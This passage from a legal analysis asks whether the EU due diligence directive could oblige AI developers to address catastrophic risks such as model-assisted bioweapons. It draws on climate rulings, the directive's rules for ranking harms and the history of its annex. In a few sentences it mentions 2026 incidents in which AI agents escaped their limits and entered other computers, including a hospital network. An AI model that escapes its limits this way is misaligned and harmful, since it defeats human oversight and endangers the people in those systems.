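In *Billy v. Australia* (2022), the UN Human Rights Committee applied the ICCPR to climate change. Eight adults from low-lying islands in the Torres Strait complained on behalf of themselves and six of their children that Australia had done too little to protect them from rising seas. The committee found that Australia had violated their right to private life, family and home under Article 17, and their right as a minority to enjoy their own culture under Article 27. A majority rejected the claim under the right to life because it thought Australia still had enough time to protect the islanders, who had said their islands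 could become uninhabitable in ten to fifteen years. Several members dissented on this point.

A developer could use the majority's reasoning to argue that governments still have years to prepare for engineered epidemics, for example by stockpiling vaccines. That would be a fair point about a danger that grows slowly, but it is much less convincing for an attack that could come without warning, or for a model that the developer has published and can no longer withdraw.

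Future generations entered the case through the finding on culture. The committee held that Australia had failed to protect the islanders' ability to pass their traditions on to their children and later generations. That right belonged to living islanders, and the future of their culture was part of what they stood to lose. Human extinction would destroy the same interest for everyone, but Article 27 protects only minorities, and point 16 of the annex refers to that article only in connection with land and livelihoods.

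In General Comment 36, the committee warns that climate change, unsustainable development and damage to the environment seriously endanger the right to life of both "present and future generations". This implies that future people will have the right once they exist, not that they have it already or that anybody has a right to be born.

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child went a little further in its General Comment 26 of 2023, on children's rights and the environment. It wrote that children "constantly arriving" are also entitled to have their rights realised, and that states are responsible for foreseeable environmental threats whose full effects may take decades to appear. Point 8 of the directive's annex bases children's right to health on the treaty this committee monitors. General Comment 26 therefore supports counting harm to children who will be ten in 2045, although it concerns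 environmental harm and is addressed to states.

### Climate rulings under other laws

Other courts have said more about future generations, but mostly under laws that the annex omits. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court decided the case usually called *Neubauer* in an order published as *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021). The complainants, many of them young, challenged a law that required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 55% from 1990 levels by 2030 but did not specify enough about cuts after that.

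The court started from a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that Germany can emit if the world is to stay within an agreed temperature limit. Whatever people emit before 2030 leaves less for later. The constitution obliges the state to act on the climate, so future governments would have to impose much harsher restrictions that could affect almost everything people do, from travel to manufacturing. The complainants would still be alive then. Because nobody knows how to remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere on a large scale, the law was already limiting their future freedom in a way no later court could undo. The judges gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to set targets for the period after 2030.

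The complainants won only in part. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected their argument that the state had failed to protect their lives and health, because the legislature had taken measures that were not plainly inadequate. They also did not win on behalf of future generations, who, the court wrote, "do not yet carry any fundamental rights in the present". The court called the state's duty towards future generations "solely objective", meaning that it binds the state but nobody has a right to enforce it.

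This distinction still matters under the directive. A supervisory authority can act without waiting for a victim to sue, but it must show that the company abused a human right, and it cannot do so if no one holds that right.

The European Court of Human Rights took a similar position in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), a case brought by an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women. The court said that states owe their duties under the European Convention to people who are alive, but it let the association sue partly because later generations would bear a growing burden from climate change. It held that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life because its climate rules had serious gaps, including the lack of a quantified limit on national emissions. It did not decide the claim under the right to life.

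The Inter-American Court of Human Rights was the most generous to future generations. Its 2025 advisory opinion recognised a right to a healthy climate, which the court said protects the shared interest of present and future generations of humans and other species. A court applying the directive could draw on this reasoning, but the directive's annex does not list the American Convention on Human Rights.

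The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave its own advisory opinion on 23 July 2025. According to the American Society of International Law, the judges unanimously held that states have binding duties to protect the climate under several bodies of law. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, a law firm's summary, adds that states owe the international community as a whole a duty to prevent significant cross-border harm. The court treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting such duties, and did not say that future people can claim rights of their own. It closed by calling climate change "an existential problem of planetary proportions", as quoted in A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis*. That passage calls for political will and creates no legal duty, though advocates for AI safety may welcome the word "existential".

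| Ruling | Law applied | In the annex? | Result | Place of future generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Billy* | ICCPR | Yes | Violations on home and culture, none on life | Living islanders may pass on their culture |
| *Neubauer* | German constitution | No | Violation of living people's future freedom | Protected by a state duty, without rights |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen* | European Convention on Human Rights | No | Violation of private and family life | A consideration, but duties are owed to the living |
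| Inter-American Court | American human rights treaties | No | Advisory: right to a healthy climate | Share in the interest the right protects |
| International Court of Justice | Climate treaties, customary law, human rights law | In part | Advisory: duties of states | A guide to interpretation |

None of these rulings supports a claim on behalf of people who would never exist. In each, the judges assumed that later generations would exist to suffer the heat and the floods.

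### Climate cases against companies

All of these rulings concern the duties of states. The most prominent attempt to apply similar reasoning to a company is *Milieudefensie v. Shell*, a case brought by the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth. In 2021 a Dutch district court ordered Shell to cut its net emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. Mussi (2026), in *Is the Glass Half Full?*, notes that the order covered emissions from Shell's operations worldwide.

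The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order on 12 November 2024. According to the New Law Journal (2024), the judges still accepted that people have a human right to be protected against dangerous climate change, and that Shell and similar companies must limit their emissions. TRT World's *Dutch appeals court overturns landmark climate ruling against Shell* reports that they would not set a percentage because they found too little scientific agreement on how much an individual company should cut. The judges also thought an order covering emissions from Shell's customers would be ineffective, because Shell could stop trading in fuels it buys from others and competitors would take over the trade.

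Both sides argued the case before the Dutch Supreme Court on 22 May 2026. Shell maintained that lawmakers, not courts, should set limits on companies, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). Milieudefensie's lawyer, Roger Cox, argued that if scientists offer several possible figures, the judges should choose one within that range. Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Milieudefensie en Shell treffen elkaar bij Hoge Raad voor zitting Klimaatzaak*, which gives the group's account, notes that Dutch judges had done this in an earlier case against the government. The Shell case was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to *Big Oil on Trial* (2026), an article by the Shell critic John Donovan. According to Chambers' legal guide *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026), the Advocate General, who advises the court, is expected to give an opinion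 by early 2027, and the judgment is expected in the second or third quarter of that year.

Two other rulings from 2026 point in opposite directions. In May, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided climate cases against BMW and Mercedes-Benz. The claimants, from the group Deutsche Umwelthilfe, tried to extend *Neubauer* to companies, arguing that the carmakers were using up the carbon budget on which the claimants' future freedom depended. According to Chambers, the judges did not accept that civil courts had a role in this. The decision was the first final ruling by a top European civil court on whether companies have a duty to reduce emissions.

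In June, however, a Paris court held that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions its customers produce when they burn its oil and gas (Sarliève 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*). Milieudefensie, which has an obvious interest in reading the ruling this way, claims that the judges rejected two of TotalEnergies' defences, that it had no influence over its customers' emissions and that an order would achieve nothing (statement in Duurzaam Ondernemen, *Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak*).

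The French case may be the most useful for AI. The claimants relied mainly on France's 2017 duty of vigilance law, a forerunner of the directive. That law lists a company's own activities and those of its subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers, but not its customers' use of its products. If the ruling rests on that law and survives any appeal, it would support the argument that a developer's own operations include releasing a model that customers can misuse.

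An AI developer would certainly repeat Shell's argument about competitors, since a rival may soon release an equally capable model. The argument worked for Shell because one trader's oil is much like another's. A developer whose model is well ahead of the others cannot use it, at least for some months. If equally dangerous models are already available to everyone, the developer would do better to argue that its own contribution to an attack was trivial.

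### How far the comparison with climate change goes

Emissions can be measured and their effects add up, so the court in *Neubauer* could say how emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide today reduces what people may emit later. The risk of an AI catastrophe has no comparable unit, and there is no budget that each new model uses up. But a single catastrophic event might be easier to attribute than climate damage, and attribution is one of the main difficulties in climate cases. Germany produces just under 2% of the world's yearly emissions, and nobody can trace a particular flood to them. If one developer's model designed a pathogen, investigators might be able to trace the whole disaster to that developer.

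In *Neubauer*, the German court allowed the complainants to sue before the harm occurred because a complaint "might be futile" afterwards. This reasoning applies even more strongly to extinction. The directive already covers potential impacts, so an authority would not need *Neubauer* to act before the harm occurs.

The idea of deferred burdens is harder to apply to AI. If a developer published a model that could design pathogens, later governments might have to monitor every laboratory and restrict who may buy genetic material. Many people alive today would lose some freedom. But the German judges could foresee later restrictions because the constitution already obliged the state to limit emissions, and no constitution contains a similar duty for AI. The restrictions would also come from governments, so it would be difficult to describe them as a developer's abuse of anyone's rights.

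Courts in climate cases can also rely on a science-based temperature limit that states have agreed on. IISD's *ICJ sets legal benchmark for climate action* reports that the International Court of Justice regards 1.5°C as the primary agreed goal. States have not agreed on an acceptable level of risk from AI, and experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. The court in the Shell case could not derive a percentage emissions cut for the company from decades of climate science, and it would be even harder for a court to derive a numerical limit for an AI company.

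An authority applying the directive may not need a number, however, because it has to decide whether the developer took appropriate measures, such as testing the model and restricting access to its dangerous abilities. The Hague judges readily accepted that Shell owed a duty but had difficulty with the size of the emissions cut. An authority that orders a developer to repair a particular safeguard does not face that difficulty.

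The closest precedents for an uncertain, sudden catastrophe are lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Before and after it began operating in 2008, a few people sued, fearing it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. A German woman argued that her government, as a member of the organisation running the collider, had to get the machine's energy limited to a "harmless amount", according to BreakingNews.ie's *Large Hadron Collider unlikely to cause apocalypse, court rules*. The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) declared her complaint inadmissible because she had not substantiated it. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), a news report, quotes the judges as saying that she could not give "a coherent account" of how the disaster would happen and that scientists overwhelmingly saw no danger. In the United States, a judge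 dismissed a similar lawsuit for failing to show a "credible threat of harm" (Zyga, *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*, 2010).

These cases show that the size of an alleged harm is not enough to get it a hearing, but not that courts refuse to consider catastrophes. In *Neubauer*, the German judges cited the collider order when they said that fundamental rights require the state to protect people from environmental degradation "of catastrophic or even apocalyptic proportions". The complainants lost that part of the case because Germany had already taken steps against climate change.

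Misuse of AI to make a biological weapon would pass the collider test fairly easily. Each step from the model to the epidemic is familiar, and some developers test for the danger themselves. It is harder to explain step by step how an AI system would kill everyone for reasons of its own. The break-ins of 2026 make the early steps, in which an agent escapes its limits and enters other computers, much easier to believe. The later steps remain disputed, but scientists have not overwhelmingly dismissed this danger as they did the collider's.

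### Rights against extinction

Some writers want the law to protect future generations as well as the living. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) treats existential risks, those that could destroy humanity's long-term potential, as a leading moral problem because of everything and everyone that would be lost. Lawyers who share this outlook sometimes call it legal longtermism. They can cite *Future generations litigation and transformative changes in environmental governance*, the introduction to an academic symposium, which finds a sharp rise in lawsuits that invoke future generations and in judgments that favour them.

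The texts of the treaties also give some support for counting harms to future generations. The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, adopted by a group of legal experts in 2023, observe that no human rights treaty limits its protection to the present. This is a good argument for protecting people who will be born later, since it suggests that a victim's date of birth should not matter. However, the principles define future generations as those that do not exist yet but will, so even this generous text does not cover people who would have lived if humanity had survived. The principles are also not binding, and the directive's annex does not list them.

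Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter surveyed more than 500 legal academics on how far the law could protect people in the future, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *Protecting Future Generations*. *Paper summary*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that about 73% at least somewhat agreed that legal methods are among the most predictable and feasible ways to do this, and that 41% thought the law could protect even people living a thousand years from now. The respondents had most confidence in environmental and constitutional law. The constitutional measures they rated most promising were spending 1% of GDP on reducing existential risks and giving future generations explicit standing to sue.

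The survey is good evidence that legal scholars take these ideas seriously, but it is poor evidence of what the directive means, because the respondents were not interpreting it. Their support for giving future generations explicit standing suggests that many saw it as a reform still to be made. A later paper, *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations* (Martínez and Winter, 2023), questions the assumption that people find such principles unintuitive. If that assumption is wrong, lawmakers might find it easier to pass new laws, but an authority would still have to apply the current definition.

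Luísa Cristina Pinto e Netto, in *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations’ “Rights”*, asks whether it is plausible, or even desirable, to treat future generations as people who hold rights today. She worries that a vague idea of future rights leaves courts unsure who may sue, what judges may decide and what remedies they can order, though she does not deny that the planet needs urgent protection. Extinction would make these problems worse, because nobody could say how many people would otherwise have been born or what they would have wanted, and there would be no one to compensate and no court to order compensation.

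Another criticism is about who speaks for future generations. *For you will still be here tomorrow*, an essay on fairness between generations, observes that many recent books on the subject, including Ord's, come from a narrow intellectual and political setting. An official who claimed to represent trillions of unborn people might instead be representing the views of a few philosophers.

Counting all those people would also make the directive hard to apply. A developer's measures must be proportionate to the severity and likelihood of the harm. If severity included every life that extinction would prevent, even a tiny risk could outweigh any cost to the company or its customers. The German judges avoided this problem in *Neubauer* by refusing to give climate protection absolute priority over other interests.

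The directive's concept of severity may be the best way to account for the distant future. Once there is an impact on living people, its severity depends partly on how many individuals "are or may be affected" and on whether the damage is irreversible. Those individuals can reasonably include people who will be born into a damaged world, but not people who will never be born. Extinction would still be more severe than a disaster from which survivors can recover, because it is irreversible.

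The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second would end human history. Under the directive, the extra harm from the second war would be about 80 million more deaths and the loss of anyone who could rebuild. Both disasters would be so severe that a developer that could help cause either would have to take the strongest measures reasonably available to it. The difference would matter only if the developer had to choose which disaster to address first. The directive would then give it a reason to start with extinction, though a much weaker one than Parfit's.

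## Must companies address unlikely but extreme harms?

Even if a court agrees that releasing a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is a potential abuse of the right to life, the developer can still argue in its defence that an attack is very unlikely and that the directive allowed it to focus on more probable harms.

The likelihood of a harm matters at every step from scoping the business to choosing preventive measures. A company could therefore exclude an unlikely catastrophe during scoping, before anyone has estimated how many people it would kill.

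### Where a company has to look

Article 8(2) of the directive's current text requires companies to carry out a scoping exercise to find the general areas "where adverse impacts are most likely to occur and to be most severe". According to Recital 39 of Omnibus I, the restriction to reasonably available information will generally rule out questioning business partners. This limit helps a clothing company with thousands of suppliers more than an AI developer, whose best evidence comes from its own tests.

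The words "most likely" and "most severe" are harder to apply. On a strict reading, an area must meet both descriptions. A developer could then ignore biological misuse, because even people who worry about it would not call it one of the most likely harms from AI. On a combined reading, the developer weighs likelihood and severity together, so extreme severity can make up for low likelihood.

The strict reading, that a harm must be both likely and severe, has some support. Article 8(2) joins the two conditions with "and", and recital 40 of Omnibus I excuses companies from requesting information from partners where they have found no "likely and severe risks". Recital 39 mentions only likelihood. Clifford Chance also summarises the duty as assessing only the most likely and severe impacts, though it does not discuss harms that are severe but unlikely.

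Taken literally, however, the strict reading can leave a company with nothing to assess. If the most likely harms are in its warehouses and the most severe are in its laboratories, no area ranks highest on both likelihood and severity. A court could avoid this result by requiring only a minimum level of each, but the directive sets no minimum. The later steps also involve weighing severity against likelihood, and there would be much less to weigh if scoping had already removed everything improbable. The combined reading is therefore better, although a developer could use the recitals to argue against it.

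The wording resembles the OECD's guidance on due diligence. Under that guidance, as quoted in slides published by HR PSOR, a Croatian business council for sustainable development, companies look for where risks are "most likely to be present and most significant". A risk can be present in a business even if harm is unlikely.

Shift, a non-profit that works on business and human rights, interprets the directive similarly in its *CSDDD Explainer Series / Identification and Prioritization* (2026). It takes likelihood at the scoping stage to mean the chance that a kind of harm is connected to the company at all. The company considers how likely the harm is to happen only later. On this view, if a company's model performs well in tests of biological knowledge, the connection already exists. But the directive says "most likely to occur", which is difficult to read as "most likely to be connected".

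An authority can make a simpler argument, even on the strict reading. Companies scope general areas, not individual harms. Releasing general-purpose models to the public is one such area, and it can produce frequent harms, such as invasions of privacy, as well as a catastrophe. Once the area qualifies for in-depth assessment, that assessment must address the biological risk too. The developer might try to define biological misuse as a separate area, but the word "general" counts against dividing the business so finely.

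### Harms the company already knows about

Under Recital 40 of Omnibus I, a company that does everything the directive requires but still misses a harm faces no penalty. This protects a developer that honestly overlooked a danger, but gives little protection to one whose safety team has described the danger in a report, because Article 10 requires companies to prevent the impacts they have identified.

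The developer would have a weak defence if it argued that its safety team found the danger in separate tests, not in the search that Article 8 requires. Article 7 obliges companies to build due diligence into all their relevant policies and risk management systems. A company could hardly comply while keeping its safety researchers' findings from the staff responsible for due diligence.

People outside the company can also get around the scoping step by complaining, because the directive treats the subject of a well-founded complaint as an identified impact. Anyone with "reasonable grounds to believe" that an adverse impact might affect them may complain. An epidemic could affect almost anyone, but a developer would say that letting almost anyone complain makes the test meaningless. If the harm could be severe, complainants are entitled to meet company representatives at an appropriate level.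 An employee who has seen worrying test results can use a separate notification mechanism, anonymously if national law allows. A notification does not automatically make the harm an identified impact, but the company would then find it difficult to claim that it had no reason to investigate.

### Ranking the harms

The in-depth assessment should establish the nature, extent, causes, severity and likelihood of each impact. Article 3(1)(v) defines severity by an impact's scale, scope or irremediable character. The company must take into account:

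- how grave the impact is, including how many individuals it affects or may affect
- how far it damages or may damage the environment
- whether it is irreversible, and how far anyone could restore the people or the environment within a reasonable time

*Prioritisation Under the CSDDD*, a commentary by the campaign group Frank Bold, points out that scale, scope or irremediability alone can be enough to make a harm severe. A deadly epidemic would score highly on all three. The directive's definition of severity does not mention likelihood, so a developer cannot call a catastrophe less severe just because it considers one unlikely.

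A company may rank impacts only if it cannot address them all at once. An AI developer large enough to be covered by the directive can often repair its data centres and improve its model's safeguards in the same month. If it must choose, Article 9 contains no rule for combining severity and likelihood.

An example with invented figures shows why the method matters. Faulty wiring at a developer's data centres has a 30% chance each year of causing an accident that kills 10 people. The developer's model has a 0.1% chance each year of enabling a biological attack that kills 1 million. Multiplying each chance by the number of deaths gives the expected deaths per year:

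- accident: 0.30 × 10 = 3
- attack: 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000

| Method | What happens to the attack |
|---|---|
| A harm must be among both the most likely and the most severe | It drops out, and the company deals only with the wiring |
| Severity and likelihood weighed together, here by multiplication | It comes first, by 1,000 expected deaths to 3 |
| Severity first, with likelihood separating harms of similar severity | It comes first, without any multiplication |

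Over ten years, the developer would have a 97% chance of at least one accident and a 1% chance of an attack. A manager who learned only from experience would repair the wiring and probably never see a reason to worry about the model. Yet the attack would still rank first by expected deaths unless its yearly chance were below about one in 333,000. That ranking would hold even if the developer's estimate were 300 times too high.

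Multiplying probability by severity can give too much weight to speculative harms. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all 8 billion people comes to eight expected deaths, more than the accident, and anyone can invent a scenario with those odds. The directive does not tell companies to do this calculation, so an authority can reasonably ask for evidence that a harm could happen before giving it any weight.

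The UN Guiding Principles put severity first. Shift concedes that the directive gives severity and likelihood equal emphasis, but recommends putting severity first for human rights and considers this compatible with the directive. It cites UN guidance that low likelihood alone is not enough reason to discount a very severe harm. Frank Bold agrees, and uses an OECD example in which a natural disaster at a power facility may have to take priority over more frequent but less serious harms.

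The UN's order and multiplication give the same result in the invented example. They differ if the yearly chance of an attack is one in 10 million. An attack then causes 0.1 expected deaths a year, so the wiring comes first under multiplication, but the attack still comes first under the UN's order. A company that followed the UN here would probably comply with Article 9. It is less clear that an authority could punish a company for putting the wiring first, because the lawmakers named severity and likelihood as criteria without ranking them.

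Shift supports its advice with the Fukushima nuclear disaster and BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Official reviews found that the companies had prepared badly because they thought such events too unlikely. These examples show that companies can make this mistake and that the consequences can be severe. But because both disasters happened, they provide little evidence of how often companies dismiss a remote danger and turn out to be right.

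According to Shift, the directive's preamble bars companies from ranking harms by how close they are to the company's operations, how much control the company has over them, how the company is involved, or whether they also create a legal risk for the business. The exclusion of control is especially relevant to AI. A developer cannot rank biological misuse lower on the grounds that it has no influence over terrorists, though this lack of influence may limit what it can do about them.

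### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

No AI catastrophe has happened, so the probability of one can't be calculated from past cases. Forecasters' estimates differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. For a disaster in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the two groups gave 12% and about 2%. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap between the groups.

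*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity, was 5%. Only about 15% of the people contacted replied, and those who worry about the subject may have been more likely to reply. The first International AI Safety Report, a review by about 100 experts published in January 2025, describes disagreement among experts over loss of control of AI. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe.

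All three sources predate the break-ins of 2026. They also concern AI as a whole, whereas an authority needs the chance that one developer's operations will cause harm. A crude conversion shows how much the disagreement would matter. It assumes, arbitrarily, that ten developers share the specialists' 3% equally over 75 years. Each would then have about a one in 25,000 chance per year of causing extinction, or 320,000 expected deaths a year. The superforecasters' figure gives about one in 200,000, or some 40,000 expected deaths a year.

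Both results are far above the three expected deaths from faulty wiring, so a company that multiplied severity by likelihood would put extinction first whichever group it believed. On the strict reading of Article 8(2), extinction would be excluded because both groups give it such a small chance. How the law combines severity and likelihood therefore matters more here than the eightfold gap between the two forecasts.

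But an authority should not base a case on these surveys, because they record opinions about the distant future and contain no information about a particular model. Better evidence would include how much the model helps in laboratory tests, how easily users get around its safeguards, and whether anyone has already tried to misuse it. Such evidence rarely produces a percentage, but the directive does not require one and allows companies to use qualitative information where appropriate.

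### Measures in proportion to the risk

After ranking the harms, the developer must take "appropriate measures", which under Article 3(1)(o) must be effective and commensurate with the harm's severity and likelihood. AusNCP, the Australian government body that promotes the OECD's guidelines, says due diligence should be more extensive when likelihood and severity are both high. A developer could cite this to argue that a severe but improbable harm calls for only modest measures.

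The inference holds for harms of similar severity, since a likely epidemic deserves more effort than an unlikely one. But it doesn't follow that a small effort is enough for a very large harm, even if that harm is unlikely. In the invented example, a safeguard that halved the chance of an attack would prevent 500 expected deaths a year, while perfect wiring would prevent three deaths a year. Even an expensive safeguard could be commensurate with a risk of that size. A filter that users bypass in minutes would not be, because it does not address the harm effectively.

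A low likelihood of harm matters more when deciding whether a company must take the most drastic measures. If tests suggest a remote chance of misuse and careful screening of users would remove most of it, an authority would struggle to show that the developer had to abandon the model. But if no safeguard works and misuse could kill a very large number of people, withholding the model may be the only measure that meets the definition.

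Article 10 also requires companies to mitigate harms they cannot prevent. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, but it can warn governments and help others prepare. The article lists collaboration with other entities as a measure, particularly where no other measure is suitable or effective. The developer might therefore work with companies that sell synthetic DNA to help them recognise dangerous orders.

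A company must revisit its estimate of how likely a harm is. Article 15 requires a new assessment at least every five years, and sooner if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that new risks may have arisen. A much more capable model would clearly provide such grounds.

### What the Commission has said so far

The European Commission has not said how companies should treat a harm that is extreme but unlikely. Article 19 requires its guidelines to cover how companies identify and rank impacts. Covington's *European Commission Seeks Public Input on CSDDD Guidelines* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that the Commission opened a consultation on 12 June 2026 and plans to adopt guidelines in the first quarter of 2027, some months before the legal deadline. The Commission later extended the consultation to 14 August, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission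 consultation on CSDDD implementation guidelines still open* (2026).

*Open Public Consultation on the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive Guidelines* (2026), the response from the German chemical industry association VCI, reproduces the Commission's questionnaire. In it, the Commission describes scoping as a search for areas where impacts are "most severe and most likely", which repeats the ambiguity with the two terms reversed. The Commission also asks whether severity or likelihood is particularly difficult to assess in some situations. The questionnaire includes a disclaimer that it is not a policy position.

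Chemical companies have dealt with dangerous products for much longer than AI developers have, so VCI's answers suggest what developers might ask for. The association wants companies to consider their influence over a business partner and whether measures are practical when they rank harms. This contradicts Article 9(2), which names only severity and likelihood. VCI also wants authorities to presume that a harm is less severe and less likely if the company's operations comply with local law. That presumption would be hard to defend for AI, because a country may have no law on dangerous models, and a pathogen made with a model's help would kill just as many people whether or not the model's release was legal.

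VCI's most important request for AI is that the guidelines say that making and selling a product cannot cause harm done by actors outside the chain of activities. If the Commission agreed, developers could cite the guidelines against treating misuse as an impact of their own operations. Shift takes nearly the opposite position, saying that companies must take reasonable steps in design and distribution "to prevent predictable misuse", but need not otherwise influence users. That duty would cover the release of a model that failed its biological safety tests.

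IHRB, a think tank on business and human rights, has asked the Commission to keep the guidelines firmly based on the UN Guiding Principles (IHRB, 2026). If the Commission does so, it will probably tell companies to give severity more weight. The guidelines help companies and authorities apply the directive and cannot change its definitions, but a developer that followed them would be difficult to punish. The Commission must also issue sector-specific guidance, but Omnibus I set no date for it, so AI developers may have to start complying without guidance for their sector.

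### The protection for lower-ranked harms

Article 9(4) protects a company that has ranked its impacts properly from penalties for the "mere fact" that it has not addressed a less significant one. A developer might claim this protection if it spent its budget on frequent harms and put off addressing an unlikely catastrophe.

The claim is difficult because it depends on the word "significant", which the directive does not define. Article 3(1)(l) does describe a severe impact as one that is "especially significant" because of its nature, scale, scope or irremediable character, and it does not mention likelihood. An authority could therefore argue that a harm that might kill a million people is never less significant than one that might kill ten. The developer would answer that Article 9 ranks impacts by both severity and likelihood, so a very improbable harm can be less significant overall.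 That answer is plausible if the chance of harm is one in a billion, but weak if it is 0.1%, as in the example.

The protection also depends on how well the company ranked the harms. Frank Bold warns that companies can face significant penalties for ranking them wrongly, and advises them to record their criteria, their data and the people they consulted. The article could not protect a developer that never considered biological misuse, because that developer made no decision about it. A company that ranks harms correctly can only postpone dealing with the less severe and less likely ones. It must turn to them once it has addressed the others within a reasonable time.

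Article 9(4) also does not mention civil liability. Article 10(6), which deals with troublesome business partners, protects companies from both penalties and liability in some circumstances, so lawmakers could have mentioned liability in Article 9(4) too. Victims might still sue a developer that ranked its risks correctly, if national law gives them a claim.

### Stopping a release

Supervisory authorities' power to order interim measures matters here because they must normally give a company time to correct any infringement they find, where correction is possible. If a developer publishes its model during that time, the harm may become impossible to prevent.

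The condition in Article 25(5)(c) is "an imminent risk of severe and irreparable harm". Mass deaths are clearly severe and irreparable, so the dispute would be about the word "imminent". An attack might come years after a model's release, if it comes at all. But only the risk has to be imminent, and if a developer plans to publish a dangerous model on Friday, the risk begins on Friday. A court might still expect more than a remote possibility, since otherwise an authority could block almost any new product. Loss of control fits "imminent" more easily, because an agent already inside a hospital's network could kill someone within minutes.

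An authority can stop a release only if it hears about the danger in time. The directive does not require a developer to announce its plans or submit its test results before a release, and the annual statement can appear as late as 12 months after the end of the financial year. An authority can demand information once it is investigating, but something has to prompt the investigation. Under Article 26, anyone with objective reasons to believe that a company is breaking the rules can send the authority a substantiated concern and ask it to protect their identity. In practice, that person would probably have to work for the developer.

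## Why did the EU use a list, and do open standards do better?

An authority that wants to stop the release of a dangerous AI model first has to match the harm to an entry in the directive's annex. The EU could have avoided this step by describing the harm in general terms and letting authorities and courts decide what those terms cover. France passed such a law in 2017 and Norway in 2021, before the European Commission wrote its proposal. The EU chose a list instead, and its institutions then argued for almost two years about what to put in it.

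### Which treaties made the list

The Commission's February 2022 proposal drew on most of the major UN human rights treaties. Besides the two covenants, it listed conventions against torture, racial discrimination, genocide and organised crime, and others that protect women, children and disabled people. It also included non-binding declarations, such as the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Only the genocide convention deals with mass killing, and it would have been little help in the biological case, because genocide requires an intention to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, which a developer that releases a model does not have.

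The European Parliament wanted a longer list. *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence* (2023), a set of 381 amendments from its legal affairs committee, added treaties on corruption, bribery, workplace safety, indigenous peoples and violence against women, as well as the Geneva Conventions on the law of war. Parliament adopted amendments on 1 June 2023 by 366 votes to 225, with 38 abstentions, according to its summary of the result, also titled *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence*.

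National governments had already shortened the list. The text that the Council of the European Union put to ministers at the end of 2022 kept only the two covenants and eight labour conventions. It even dropped the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the negotiators restored a year later.

| Position | Human rights instruments | Fundamental labour conventions | Named rights and prohibitions |
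|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, February 2022 | 14 | 8 | 20 |
| Council, late 2022 | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| Parliament's committee, May 2023 | 20 | 10 | 22 |
| Final text, 2024 | 3 | 8 | 16 |

One of Parliament's amendments came close to the subject of AI by adding harm to health, "such as causing epidemics", to the entry on environmental degradation. It also deleted the requirement that the degradation be measurable. The amendment would have put epidemics in the binding annex and not just in recital 35. But an authority would still have had to show environmental degradation, so Parliament's version also might not have covered a virus that spreads only between people. Another amendment replaced the entry on biological diversity, the only one that mentions modified organisms, with broad categories such as "biodiversity loss".

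Some of the Council's changes helped victims of AI misuse. The Commission had taken the right to life from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has no committee of experts to interpret it. The Council tied the right to Article 6(1) of the ICCPR, which does have one, and so made General Comment 36 relevant. The Council's draft also added the example of the security guards, introduced by the word "including". The final compromise, which the Council circulated in February 2024, changed this to the more open "includes, but is not restricted to".

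### Certainty against indivisibility

The directive allows fines of up to 3% of a company's turnover, so companies have a fair claim to know beforehand what it forbids. The Commission's explanatory memorandum presents the limited range of harms as one way to keep the law proportionate, because the law covers only environmental impacts that selected treaties can clearly define. Large companies asked for legal certainty in the public consultation, and about three quarters of those that replied agreed that the EU needed to act.

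The EU also had its own reason to use a list. It based the directive on its powers over the internal market, which allow it to remove differences between national laws that distort competition. Authorities in 27 countries will enforce the directive. If it prohibited "serious harm" without a list, a French authority might block a model that an Irish one allowed, at least until the EU's Court of Justice settled the matter. A list leaves less room for such disagreements, though it doesn't prevent them.

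Governments also worried about legitimacy. Human rights treaties bind states, so a company might reasonably ask why it should answer for its government's promise. The Council of the European Union responded by listing only treaties that every member state had ratified. This test does not explain the final list very well. Amnesty International and its partners point out that all member states have ratified every core UN human rights treaty except those on migrant workers and enforced disappearance. Seven treaties therefore pass the test, but the final annex lists only three. It omits the conventions on torture, racial discrimination, women and disabled people.

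In its note, the Council also described its choice as a "minimum list" recognised in international standards. This is nearly right, because under the UN Guiding Principles companies should refer at least to the two covenants, the Universal Declaration and the basic labour principles. But the Council treated this minimum as almost the whole duty, while under the Guiding Principles it is a starting point for companies that must respect all internationally recognised rights.

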